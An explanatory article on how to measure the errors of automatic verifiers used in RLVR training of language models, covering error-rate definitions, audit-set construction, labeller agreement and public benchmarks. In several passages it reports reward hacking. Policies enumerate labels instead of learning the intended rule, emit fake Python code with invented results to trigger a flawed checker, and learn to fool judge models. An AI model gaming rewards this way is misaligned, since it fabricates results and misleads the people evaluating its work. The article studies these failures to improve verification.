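# Measuring how often a verifier is wrong, before and during reinforcement learning

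## Which error rates does a verifier have, and which of them matter for training?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or programming exercises with tests. The model attempts each task several times, an automatic checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Calculating the reward takes little computing power and no human annotator.

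A verifier makes mistakes. A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2", and a short list of tests may pass a broken program. Training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, whether or not it is correct. The verifier's error rate can mean the share of correct outputs it rejects, the share of incorrect outputs it accepts, the share of accepted outputs that are incorrect, or the share of all outputs it misjudges.

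### One step of training

The model under training is the *policy*: for each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a training step into four parts. The policy produces a group of outputs, or *rollouts*, for the same prompt. The *verifier*, which may be a program or another model, gives each rollout a reward r of 1 if it accepts and 0 if it rejects. The training algorithm then turns each reward into an *advantage* by comparing it with the rest of the group:

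A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. This recipe goes by the name of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO.

If the verifier accepts two of eight rollouts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If one of the two accepted rollouts is wrong, the update reinforces it as strongly as the correct one. When all eight get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

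Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by what they compare an output with. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it matches a reference, using string rules, numeric tolerances or symbolic algebra. Execution-based checkers run the output, for example by running a program against unit tests or checking a formal proof with a proof assistant such as Lean. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge an output against a reference answer. Some newer set-ups replace the reference with a rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to score.

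### Verdict against truth

Counting a verifier's mistakes requires *gold labels*, which are judgements of whether an output is correct that people trust more than the verifier's. An *audit set* is a sample of outputs that have both a gold label and the verifier's verdict. The designer chooses what "correct" means. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as a right final answer, then a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a wrongly accepted output.

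Write θ for the policy's *true accuracy*, the share of its outputs that are correct, and a for the *acceptance rate*, the share that the verifier accepts. Two error rates describe the verifier. The *false-positive rate* f is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. The *false-negative rate* m is the share of correct outputs that it rejects; 1 − m is its *recall*. Every output then falls into one of four cells:

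| | Correct (share θ) | Incorrect (share 1 − θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (share a) | θ(1 − m) | (1 − θ)f |
| Rejected (share 1 − a) | θm | (1 − θ)(1 − f) |

Adding up the top row gives the acceptance rate:

a = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f

*Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, which is the top-left cell divided by the whole top row:

precision = θ(1 − m) / a

The same division in the bottom row gives the *false-omission rate*, θm / (1 − a), which is the share of rejected outputs that are correct. The top-right cell, (1 − θ)f, is the *false-positive mass*, the share of all outputs that are both incorrect and accepted. *Youden's J* combines the two error rates as J = 1 − f − m. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect outputs equally often, and negative for one that accepts incorrect outputs more often than correct ones.

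For example, a verifier that accepts 2% of incorrect outputs (f = 2%) and rejects 10% of correct ones (m = 10%) might score 1,000 outputs from each of two policies, one that is right half the time and one that is right 5% of the time. The better policy produces 500 correct outputs, of which the verifier accepts 450, and 500 incorrect ones, of which it accepts 10. The weaker policy produces 50 correct outputs, of which the verifier accepts 45, and 950 incorrect ones, of which it accepts 19.

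| | θ = 50% | θ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate a | 46.0% | 6.4% |
| Precision | 97.8% | 70.3% |
| False-omission rate | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| False-positive mass | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Youden's J | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The share of wrong outputs among the rewarded ones rose from about 2% to about 30% between the columns, even though the verifier stayed the same. The odds that an accepted output is correct equal θ/(1 − θ) multiplied by (1 − m)/f, which is 45 for this verifier. Those odds are therefore 45 to 1 when the policy is right half the time, but only about 2.4 to 1 when it is right 5% of the time. Because precision depends on both the verifier and the policy, a precision figure can't be carried over to another model or a harder set of prompts unless the policy's accuracy is reported with it.

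Papers do not always make clear which denominator an error rate uses. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), an experiment with incomplete unit tests, reports that 8.82% of rewarded rollouts were false positives. That figure is 1 minus precision, and f could be much higher or lower. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that the same verifier can look very good on one measure and very bad on another. When a language model checked its own answers to olympiad problems, almost everything it rejected was wrong, but it rejected only 9–13% of the wrong answers, so f was 87–91%. If an audit set contains no correct outputs, the denominator of m is zero and m cannot be estimated. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faulty verifiers, rightly reports "N/A" rather than zero in that case.

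### When the verifier returns no verdict

The four cells leave out outputs on which the verifier never reaches a decision. A program may run past its time limit, a judge may reply in a form the training code cannot parse, or the policy may hit its length limit before answering. Training code has to assign some reward anyway, usually zero. Rad and colleagues note that their training library gives truncated rollouts zero reward, and that this adds systematic false negatives and lowers the effective J.

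Suppose that 40 out of 500 correct outputs time out, and that the verifier rejects 46 of the remaining 460. Then m is 10% if the time-outs are excluded and 17.2% if they are counted as rejections. The first figure describes the checker's logic, and the second describes the reward that the policy receives. Time-outs and wrong rejections also need different repairs, since a longer time limit won't fix a faulty comparison rule. It makes sense to record "no verdict" as a third outcome, separately for correct and incorrect outputs, and to state what reward it earned. Gupta and Joshi's proposed reporting protocol likewise includes a verifier's coverage and its rate of invalid responses.

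The reference used for the audit can fail in the same way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined 2,821 programs that looked like false positives because they passed the deployed tests but not a larger test suite. Only 47.57% were actually wrong (95% interval: 36.4% to 60.5%). The rest failed the larger suite for other reasons, including time-outs, defective tests, and test inputs that the task did not allow.

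### What published rates look like

Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, their precision is at least 0.99 and their average recall is 0.86 to 0.93, so m is roughly 7–14%. On general-science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. Much of this depends on configuration. Four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. This is a false-omission rate, and m could be much smaller if the checker accepted most of the correct responses.

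Unit tests tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. The original tests of MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, accept 15.3% of a base model's programs that an extended test suite rejects, although the caveat about defective tests applies to this number too. The direction of the error depends on who wrote the tests. When language models were asked to write repair tests for coding tasks, their tests were defective 61.9% of the time, and the defective tests rejected the known-good solution.

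Model-based verifiers usually lean towards accepting answers. The table below lists three verifiers from the survey, with J and precision calculated from the identities above. For the two verifiers tested on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, the survey gives percentages of "false positives" and "false negatives" without stating a denominator; they are treated here as f and m.

| Verifier | f | m | J | Precision at θ = 50% | Precision at θ = 5% |
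|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 71% | 12% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on calibration sets | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 97% | 62% |

The 0% false positive rate comes from a finite sample, so the true rate could be slightly above zero. At θ = 5%, an f of 0.5% would lower the rule-based checker's precision to 90%. The verifiers in the second and third rows have similar J values, but when correct outputs are rare, the language-model verifier gives almost all its rewards to wrong outputs, while the reward model gives most of its rewards to correct ones.

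Almost all the rates in the survey come from fixed sets of outputs, as Gupta and Joshi stress. During training, the outputs being verified change as the policy changes, so the verifier's error rates may drift too.

### Precision or J?

Precision is the share of rewarded outputs that are correct. The false-omission rate is the share of rejected outputs that are correct, so it indicates how much a developer could gain by checking rejected outputs again. Formulas that correct a measured score or a reward for verifier error use both f and m, or in some cases only m. J measures how much of the learning signal remains when errors are random.

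J has that role because it is the difference between the average reward of a correct output, 1 − m, and that of an incorrect one, f. With a perfect verifier, this difference would be 1. The policy learns from the difference because subtracting the group mean removes anything that correct and incorrect outputs have in common. J also appears in the acceptance rate, which can be written as a = f + Jθ, so when true accuracy rises by ten points, the average reward rises by 10J points.

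Gupta and Joshi list the question of which number a developer should try to improve among the field's open disputes. They report that *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) advises prioritising precision, and that Rad and colleagues advise maximising J rather than precision alone.

Precision intuitively matters more than recall, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces a mistake, whereas rejecting a correct one wastes a good example. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, a mid-sized open model, on MBPP, using a language model judge to predict whether each test would pass instead of running the tests. The policy's reward on held-out problems, scored by real tests, peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 when real tests supplied the training reward. Both judges had recall above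 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision.

High recall was clearly not enough, but the experiment cannot show that precision caused the result, and the revised text of the paper no longer claims that it did. Each judge scored only the outputs of the policy it was training, and precision falls when the policy gets worse, even if f and m stay the same, as in the worked example. There was also only one run per judge.

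Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, and their own analysis explains why this could not settle the matter either. In that design all rollouts in a group shared the same random decisions: with probability m, every correct rollout in the group lost its reward, and with probability f, every incorrect one gained it. If only one of these happens, all rewards in the group become equal and the signal vanishes. If both happen, the signal reverses. The chances of an intact, reversed or erased signal are (1 − f)(1 − m), fm and f + m − 2fm, and swapping f and m changes none of them. (Intact minus reversed comes to 1 − f − m, so the average signal again shrinks by the factor J.)

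In a theoretical model of GRPO under random errors, Rad and colleagues find that accuracy rises when J is positive, stays the same when J is zero, and falls when J is negative. They argue that when J is positive, noise mainly slows training down. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, flipping the verdicts of a test-based oracle at chosen rates, with five runs per setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt.

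| J | f | m | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results follow the order of J, but of the two verifiers with J = 0.3, the one that erred only by accepting wrong programs did worse. Rad and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure J early and add that "False positives are especially dangerous." Although they put J first, they do not treat false positives and false negatives as interchangeable.

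Rad and colleagues connect this gap to their predictions for the late stage of training. That seems mistaken, because those predictions favour the verifier without false negatives, which did worse. Another part of their theory fits better. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the expected difference in advantage between a correct and an incorrect output is J/σ rather than J, where σ = √(a(1 − a)). At a true accuracy of 12.8%, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of outputs, so σ is 0.19 and J/σ is 1.56. The verifier with only false positives accepts 74%, so σ is 0.44 and J/σ is 0.68. In groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the difference shrinks to roughly 0.75 against 0.60, because most groups scored by the stricter verifier contain no accepted rollout. This still favours the verifier that did better in the experiment. The order reverses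 when most outputs are correct. On this reading, false positives do more harm than false negatives when the policy is weak for its task, which is also when they reduce precision most, and much of the dispute comes from leaving θ out.

Still, there are good reasons not to rely too heavily on J. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the claim that noise only slows training, using two small Qwen2.5 models on the school-mathematics set GSM8K, and found that the accuracy gap persisted even with substantially more rollouts per prompt. The grouping of errors also matters. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues with f and m both at 10%, and so J at 0.8, the best score was 0.891 when errors hit whole groups at once and 0.864 when they hit individual rollouts, though the second figure comes from two runs.

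A more basic objection is that real verifiers rarely err at random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) separate random errors, which depend only on whether the output is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on the content of the prompt and output. They trained models on decimal arithmetic with an exact verifier, altered so that it also accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its success rate ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with the unaltered verifier. When it was "Certainly", the success rate stalled at 64.3%. They also found that performance can collapse completely even when the verifier's initial f is very low, and such a verifier would have passed an audit on both precision and J.

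Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, forecast the form that exploitation takes from two other properties of the verifier, selection error and gap sign, and from a short pilot run that shows how often the reward reaches its maximum. It is still unclear whether this works for other tasks. For random errors, it is enough to report f, m and θ, because precision, J and every other quantity defined here can be calculated from them. For systematic errors, one also has to know which outputs trigger them.

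None of the three can be calculated from the training log, which records only a. An acceptance rate of 46% could come from the worked example's verifier scoring a policy that is right half the time, a perfect verifier scoring a policy that is right 46% of the time, or a verifier with f = 35% and m = 10% scoring a policy that is right 20% of the time. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that everything observed during a training run, not just the average acceptance rate, is in general insufficient to detect accepted errors. Their remedy adds feedback about correctness from audits, which requires gold labels.

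## How is a gold-labelled audit set built?

Most of the effort in building an audit set goes into the gold labels, which people or programs must assign without using the verifier's verdicts. If the labels are wrong more often than the verifier is, the audit mostly measures labelling errors.

### Deciding what counts as correct

Audit designers have to write down what "correct" means before anyone labels an output. Besides a right final answer and valid reasoning, they can check for the behaviour that the task was meant to teach. Gupta and Joshi describe an inductive-logic benchmark on which models should find a general rule, but the checker tests only the labels that the rule predicts. Models trained with this checker learned to list the labels one by one, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker was right to accept those outputs if "correct" means a right final answer, but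 they were false positives if it means the intended behaviour.

If both the answer and the reasoning matter, it makes sense to label each separately for every output. With a single label, the error rate combines the verifier's mistakes with the effects of the designer's decision to reward answers alone.

Labellers need detailed rules even for deciding whether a final answer is correct. For *VerifyBench*, a test set for verifiers in mathematics and the natural sciences, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) told labellers to treat "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer and to check units in physics. If a model derived the right result but stated a wrong final answer, labellers marked the output wrong. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which the usual equivalence rules lead to wrong judgements. An unsimplified formula that equals the reference should still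 fail if the question asked for a simplified expression. When the reference lists several acceptable answers, a response needs to match only one.

### Drawing and labelling the outputs

The developer should sample outputs from the policy to be trained, using the same prompts, sampling settings and length limit as in training. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. A simple random sample is the easiest to interpret, though it may contain few of the verifier's errors.

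The verifier scores every output exactly as it would during training, and the labellers don't see the result, because someone who sees "accepted" next to a long derivation may read it less critically. For the standard set of *VerifyBench*, an unrelated test set with the same name, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed labellers suggested verdicts from the language model Llama-3.3-70B, which the labellers could correct. For the harder set, they showed no suggestions. The labellers clearly didn't simply accept the suggestions, since the same model later agreed with only 83.25% of the final labels in the standard set. But that figure doesn't show how many wrong suggestions they left uncorrected, and an audit of Llama-3.3-70B on this set would miss exactly those errors.

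At least two people should label each output independently. If each is wrong 3% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 5.8% of outputs and agree on a wrong label for only 0.09%. Most mistakes therefore show up as disagreements, which a third person can settle. Yan and colleagues sent disagreements to one of two doctoral students, who could see both labels and choose the subject areas they knew best. Li and colleagues had two annotators and a reviewer go through every item, and two annotators later cross-checked 200 items per subject. The 0.09% figure underestimates shared mistakes, however, because two people who rely on the same wrong answer key will make the same mistake.

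Some outputs have no defensible label, for example because the question is ambiguous or the reference answer is wrong. Yan and colleagues gave labellers an "invalid" button, which removed an item from the set, and a "skip" button for items they could not judge with confidence. Liu and colleagues instead kept flawed items under a third label, "Invalid", which they also used for truncated or endlessly repetitive responses. This label covers about 7% of their test set.

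It is better to keep undecidable outputs in an audit set, because the verifier will still accept or reject outputs like them during training. Suppose labellers find that 485 of 500 accepted outputs are correct and 5 are incorrect, and cannot decide on the other 10. Precision then lies between 97.0% and 99.0%, depending on how many of the 10 are correct. Dropping the 10 gives about 99.0%, the top of that range.

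The finished set has to stay out of the policy's training data and out of any tuning of the verifier. If a developer repairs a comparison rule after studying its failures on the audit set, the repaired verifier has to be tested on a fresh sample. Liu and colleagues made sure that their test set shared no items with the training data of their verifier, CompassVerifier. But they also found more than 30 recurring error patterns in the labellers' written reasons, and they used such patterns to train the verifier. This can tune a verifier to the kinds of difficulty found in a test set, even if it has never seen any of the items.

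### When labellers disagree

Raw agreement, the share of outputs to which two labellers give the same label, looks high whenever one label dominates. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each kept their own proportion of "correct" labels but assigned them at random. If both call half of the outputs correct and agree on 95% of all outputs, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.90. If both call only 5% of the outputs correct, chance agreement is 90.5%, and the same 95% agreement gives a kappa of 0.47. Because a weak policy produces few correct outputs, an audit of one should report kappa as well as raw agreement, calculated from the labels before any discussion. Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.88 to 0.92 without saying which statistic they used, which makes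 the figure hard to compare with others.

The way to resolve a conflict between labellers depends on its cause. If one labeller misread the output, a second look settles it. Often the written rules don't cover the case, for instance whether a rounded decimal may replace an exact fraction. The team then has to add a rule and relabel every earlier output it affects. Li and colleagues followed roughly this procedure. Their annotators took disputed cases to the team that set the standards, and documented representative ones to refine the guidelines. Where experts understand each other and still disagree, a forced majority vote hides their uncertainty. It is more accurate to label the output "undecidable", and the team can calculate the error rates once under each expert's reading.

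The procedure for resolving disagreements between labellers should be set before labelling starts. An adjudicator who makes up rules along the way, knowing what the verifier decided, can easily settle doubtful cases in the verifier's favour. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a way to correct a model judge's scores with human labels. They assume that labellers agree or that a predefined protocol resolves their disagreements, and they then treat the human labels as the truth.

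### Where gold labels can come from

| Source | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Skilled reading time for every output | Slips, vague criteria, reliance on a wrong answer key |
| Extended or hidden tests | Writing the tests for each task; running them is cheap | Errors that no test triggers; defective tests that reject correct programs |
| Formal proof | Translating the problem into a formal statement | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
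| Panel of stronger models | Computing time for every output | Mistakes that the models share |

Experts are the most flexible source of labels, but also the slowest. The responses that Li and colleagues collected average 4,553 tokens (word fragments), so two labellers who each read all 3,989 responses would read about 36 million tokens in total. Experts who only compare outputs with a reference answer also repeat its mistakes, so labellers need permission to overrule it. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of labelled reasoning steps.

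Additional tests catch many wrong programs that the deployed tests let through. According to the same survey, expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered measured success rates by up to 19.3–28.9%. But a failed test is weak evidence on its own that a program is wrong, so someone has to look at the failures. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, only about half of the apparent false positives were wrong programs.

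Even a formal proof can leave a gold label wrong, because the proof assistant Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and that statement may not match the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove. One system that automatically translated answers into formal statements and then proved them had a precision of 84.5%, lower than many of the verifiers one might want to audit.

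*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a panel of models can replace people in judging whether a response meets a single requirement, such as a word limit or a friendly tone. When four models from different companies all agreed, they matched the human labels 96.6% of the time. When they split, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time, worse than the best single model, OpenAI's o3, at 79.9%. Adding two models that read the panel's reasons, and keeping only the cases where those two agreed, raised accuracy on disputed cases to 85.4%.

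These results suggest accepting a panel's label when it is unanimous and having people label the disputed cases. But even unanimous labels were wrong 3.4% of the time, so an audit meant to measure an error rate of 1% should also have people check a random sample of them.

### What label errors do to the estimate

Suppose that labellers call a share u of correct outputs incorrect and a share w of incorrect outputs correct, and that these mistakes have nothing to do with the verifier's verdicts. If P is the verifier's true precision, the audit will on average show

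apparent precision = P(1 − u) + (1 − P)w

If a verifier has perfect precision (P = 1) and u = 1%, the audit estimates its precision at 99%. Labelling more outputs does not help, because the estimate converges to 99%. A verifier whose true precision is 99.8% would get almost the same estimate, about 98.8%.

The remedy is to check every apparent error again. If 20 of 10,000 accepted outputs are incorrect and labellers wrongly flag 1% of the correct ones (u = 1%), the audit finds about 120 apparent errors, of which about 100 are labelling mistakes. Rechecking 120 outputs takes little work and removes nearly all of those mistakes.

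Rechecking only the disagreements misses errors that the labeller and the verifier share. If labellers also miss one in ten real errors (w = 10%), two of the 20 incorrect outputs are labelled "correct" and never rechecked. The recheck can then only move the estimate in the verifier's favour. Mixing in some outputs on which the labeller and the verifier agreed prevents the adjudicators from telling which items are suspect. It also gives a rough idea of w, although the sample will rarely include the two mislabelled outputs among nearly 9,900.

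Label errors distort f and m more unevenly than precision, because they move outputs into the wrong denominator:

apparent f = [(1 − θ)f(1 − w) + θ(1 − m)u] / [(1 − θ)(1 − w) + θu]

The second term in the numerator consists of correct outputs that the verifier accepted but labellers called incorrect. Its weight grows with the policy's accuracy θ. For a verifier that never accepts an incorrect output and rejects 10% of correct ones, with u = 1% and w = 0, the apparent f is 0.05% when θ is 5%, 0.9% when θ is 50%, and 7.4% when θ is 90%. As the policy improves, the unchanged verifier will seem to get worse, which a developer could easily mistake for drift.

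Labelling errors similarly inflate the measured false-negative rate when correct outputs are rare. Suppose a verifier has f = 2% and m = 10%, and the policy is right 5% of the time. If labellers call 1% of incorrect outputs correct and make no other mistakes, m appears to be 24%. Rejected outputs labelled "correct" therefore need a second look as well.

### When the gold judge shares the verifier's faults

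Unrelated label errors usually make a good verifier look worse than it is. Shared errors make it look better. Let s be the share of the verifier's false positives that the gold judge also accepts. If the gold judge makes no other mistakes,

apparent f = f(1 − s) / (1 − fs)

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of incorrect outputs, and the judge used to audit it also accepts 80% of those. The verifier's f then appears to be about 1%. No agreement statistic reveals the problem, because the verifier and the judge agree on the incorrect outputs they both accept. The risk is highest when both are language models from the same family, but a shared answer key or a shared routine for extracting the final answer has the same effect.

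Training can also produce outputs that fool the gold judge. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy trained against a reasoning judge learned to fool both judges and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

RubricEval shows how hard it is to rule out circularity after a set has been labelled. Its Hard subset keeps a label only if o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agree on it. When Pan and colleagues scored twelve models on this subset, o3 came first, with a balanced accuracy (the average of 1 − f and 1 − m) of 84.81%. It may be the best judge, since it also led on the separate human-labelled set. DeepSeek-R1 also helped to set the labels but reached only 73.55%, behind several models that had no part in them. The Hard scores alone don't show how much of a model's result comes from skill and how much from agreeing with its own labels.

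Humans checked 160 labels from the whole benchmark and agreed with 85.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.70. A judge that always agreed with the human labellers would therefore score only about 85% on such a sample, and a judge that made the same errors as the panel could score higher.

The best protection against errors shared by the verifier and the gold judge is a gold judge that works by a different mechanism, such as running a program instead of asking a second model to read it. Where that is impossible, people can label a random sample of the outputs that both accepted. The sample gives a direct estimate of the number of shared false positives, which all fall in that group.

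### Public verifier test sets

Several teams have published labelled outputs that anyone can use to test a verifier. The teams differed considerably in how they chose the outputs and who labelled them.

| Test set | Size | Outputs from | Labels from | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench, standard (Yan and colleagues) | 2,000 | 22 models | Two people, a third for conflicts; model suggestions visible | 50% |
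| VerifyBench-Hard (Yan and colleagues) | 1,000 | 18 open models | Two people, a third for conflicts; no suggestions | 29% |
| VerifyBench (Li and colleagues) | 3,989 | One model, QwQ-32B | Two people and a reviewer | 45% |
| VerifierBench (Liu and colleagues) | Selected from 1.3 million responses | More than 50 models | People, for cases on which models disagreed | About 4 correct to 6 incorrect, plus 7% invalid |
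| RubricEval (Pan and colleagues) | 3,486 | Nine open models | Panel of models; people checked 160 | Not stated |

Most of the published scores are accuracies, which blend the two error rates in proportions that depend on the test set. If a share c of the items is correct,

accuracy = c(1 − m) + (1 − c)(1 − f)

When c is one half, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so scores on Yan and colleagues' standard set convert directly into Youden's J. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 95.85% (J = 0.92) and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 93.15% (J = 0.86). The rule-based checker math-verify scored 66.95% (J = 0.34), mainly because it did little better than chance on the multiple-choice and text answers that make up half of the items.

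On the Hard set GPT-4o fell to 72.60%, while math-verify rose to 76.00%. The rise is an effect of the mix. Because 70.9% of the Hard items are incorrect, a program that rejected everything would score 70.9%, more than several of the language models did. If math-verify never accepts an incorrect output, its two scores imply that its recall actually dropped, from 34% to 18%. (The paper's text gives 72.4% as the highest score on the Hard set, but its results table has two models at 87.9%: gpt-oss-120b and the largest CompassVerifier.)

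Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, whatever the mix of positive and negative examples. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on RubricEval is 84.41% on the Easy subset and 55.97% on the Hard subset, so its J is 0.69 on Easy and 0.12 on Hard.

Li and colleagues report recall as well as accuracy, so both error rates can be worked out. With full responses as input and very short verdicts as output, xVerify-9B-C, a model trained specially for verification, had an accuracy of 90.96% and a recall of 84.76%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 83.52% and a recall of 93.74%. Since 45% of the items are correct, f is roughly 4% for xVerify-9B-C and 25% for Qwen2.5-7B. The general model accepts about six times as many incorrect answers, although its accuracy is only seven points lower.

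### Why a public score doesn't carry over

If test sets differed from a policy's outputs only in the share of correct items, a developer could take f and m from a public set and insert the policy's own θ. Unfortunately, f and m are themselves averages over different kinds of outputs. For f,

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each f with a subscript is the false-positive rate on one kind of output and each weight is that kind's share of the policy's incorrect outputs. The formula for m is the same with correct outputs. Another policy, or another set of prompts, has other weights. In the results just mentioned, xVerify-9B-C had a recall of 92.81% in physics and 54.14% in mathematics. Its overall m is about 15%, but a developer who trained only on mathematics problems like these would face an m of about 46%.

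Selection deliberately changes the share of each kind of output in the audit set. For VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues kept outputs on which five chosen models had split two against three. Either two or three of the five models are right on each of these outputs, so their average accuracy at the time of selection had to be between 40% and 60%, however good they are on ordinary outputs. The same five models averaged 60.6% when scored on the finished set.

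This kind of filtering also removes errors that the filtering models share. Liu and colleagues discarded every response on which three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes agreed (for some mathematics sets, math-verify also had to agree). An incorrect answer that all of them accepted never reached a human labeller. A verifier that also accepts such answers would not score lower on the audit set, but it could still reward a policy for them during training.

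The verifier's settings also affect its measured accuracy. When Li and colleagues limited verdicts to eight tokens, the Qwen3 models returned no valid judgements. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B reached 91.11% overall accuracy, the highest of any model they tested.

Public scores still help to discard weak verifiers. Yan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with several verifiers and found that higher-scoring judges led to larger gains, while weak ones could leave the model worse than before. Gupta and Joshi treat such accuracy as a coarse guide: judges at or below 81% made a policy worse than it was at the start, and judges at or above 92% improved it. Among verifiers that are accurate enough to use, the ranking is less informative. According to the survey, xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than math-verify, yet using it for rewards improved the trained model by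 only 0.8 points more.

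## Can correct labels be constructed instead of collected?

A tester can sometimes write outputs whose correct labels are known in advance, so nobody has to judge them. For example, if the reference answer is 1/2, "0.5" is correct and "1/3" is incorrect. A program can produce thousands of such cases from a list of reference answers.

Software testers call this approach *metamorphic testing*. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose results are hard to check directly. The tester doesn't need to know the correct result, only how two results should relate. For example, it is hard to confirm that a route through a large network is the shortest one. But if every connection has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B equals the shortest distance from B to A, so a program that returns two different distances must contain an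 error.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) constructs labels to test verifiers of mathematical answers. A program rewrites the reference answer and gives the verifier both versions. If the rewrite preserves the meaning, any rejection is a proven false negative, and if it changes the meaning, any acceptance is a proven false positive.

The proof covers only the comparison with the reference. It won't reveal a wrong answer key, and it doesn't hold for questions that ask for an answer in a particular form.

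### Xin's audit of four verifiers

Xin used 4,990 reference answers. Most came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math, three collections of mathematics problems, but 2,000 were synthetic, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the collected answers. A program applied 43 transformations, grouped into 14 categories, and the audit recorded 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers:

- math-verify in its default set-up, which looks for answers in LaTeX, the standard code for typesetting formulas
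- math-verify restricted to plain expressions
- a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, which tidies up both answers and compares the text
- a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra with the Python library SymPy

Xin scored each verifier only on the categories it is supposed to handle, which are listed in a "contract matrix", so not every rejection counted as an error. Assigning the categories took judgement, so Xin published the assignments for others to contest.

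The acceptance rates of 53.8% to 95.2% mentioned earlier come from this audit. Xin describes them as a spread on identical inputs, but the contract matrix removed thousands of rewrites for two of the verifiers. Xin reports the rejection rates for those rewrites separately, so the rewrites can be added back, as in the third column of figures below.

| Verifier | Rewrites scored | Accepted | Accepted out of all 31,266 | No verdict |
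|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 0% |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 41.7% | 0% |

On the full set, the string normaliser no longer outperforms the cascade. The relevant column depends on the task. A developer whose problems never have sets as answers can ignore a verifier's failures on sets, but if some answers are sets, those failures lose the policy reward whether or not the verifier is claimed to support sets.

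The last column shows why Xin counted crashes separately. The cascade was right about every equivalent rewrite it judged, and all its failures were crashes on answers it could not parse. It never returned a verdict for sets or unreduced fractions. The string normaliser always returned a verdict, and its failures were correct answers that it rejected.

Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of failures in math-verify's LaTeX set-up and 74.1% in its plain-expression set-up. Both set-ups accepted the LaTeX code for one half but rejected it with a full stop or line break after it. Xin concludes that much of the problem is trivial to fix, whereas an earlier report had blamed such failures on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX.

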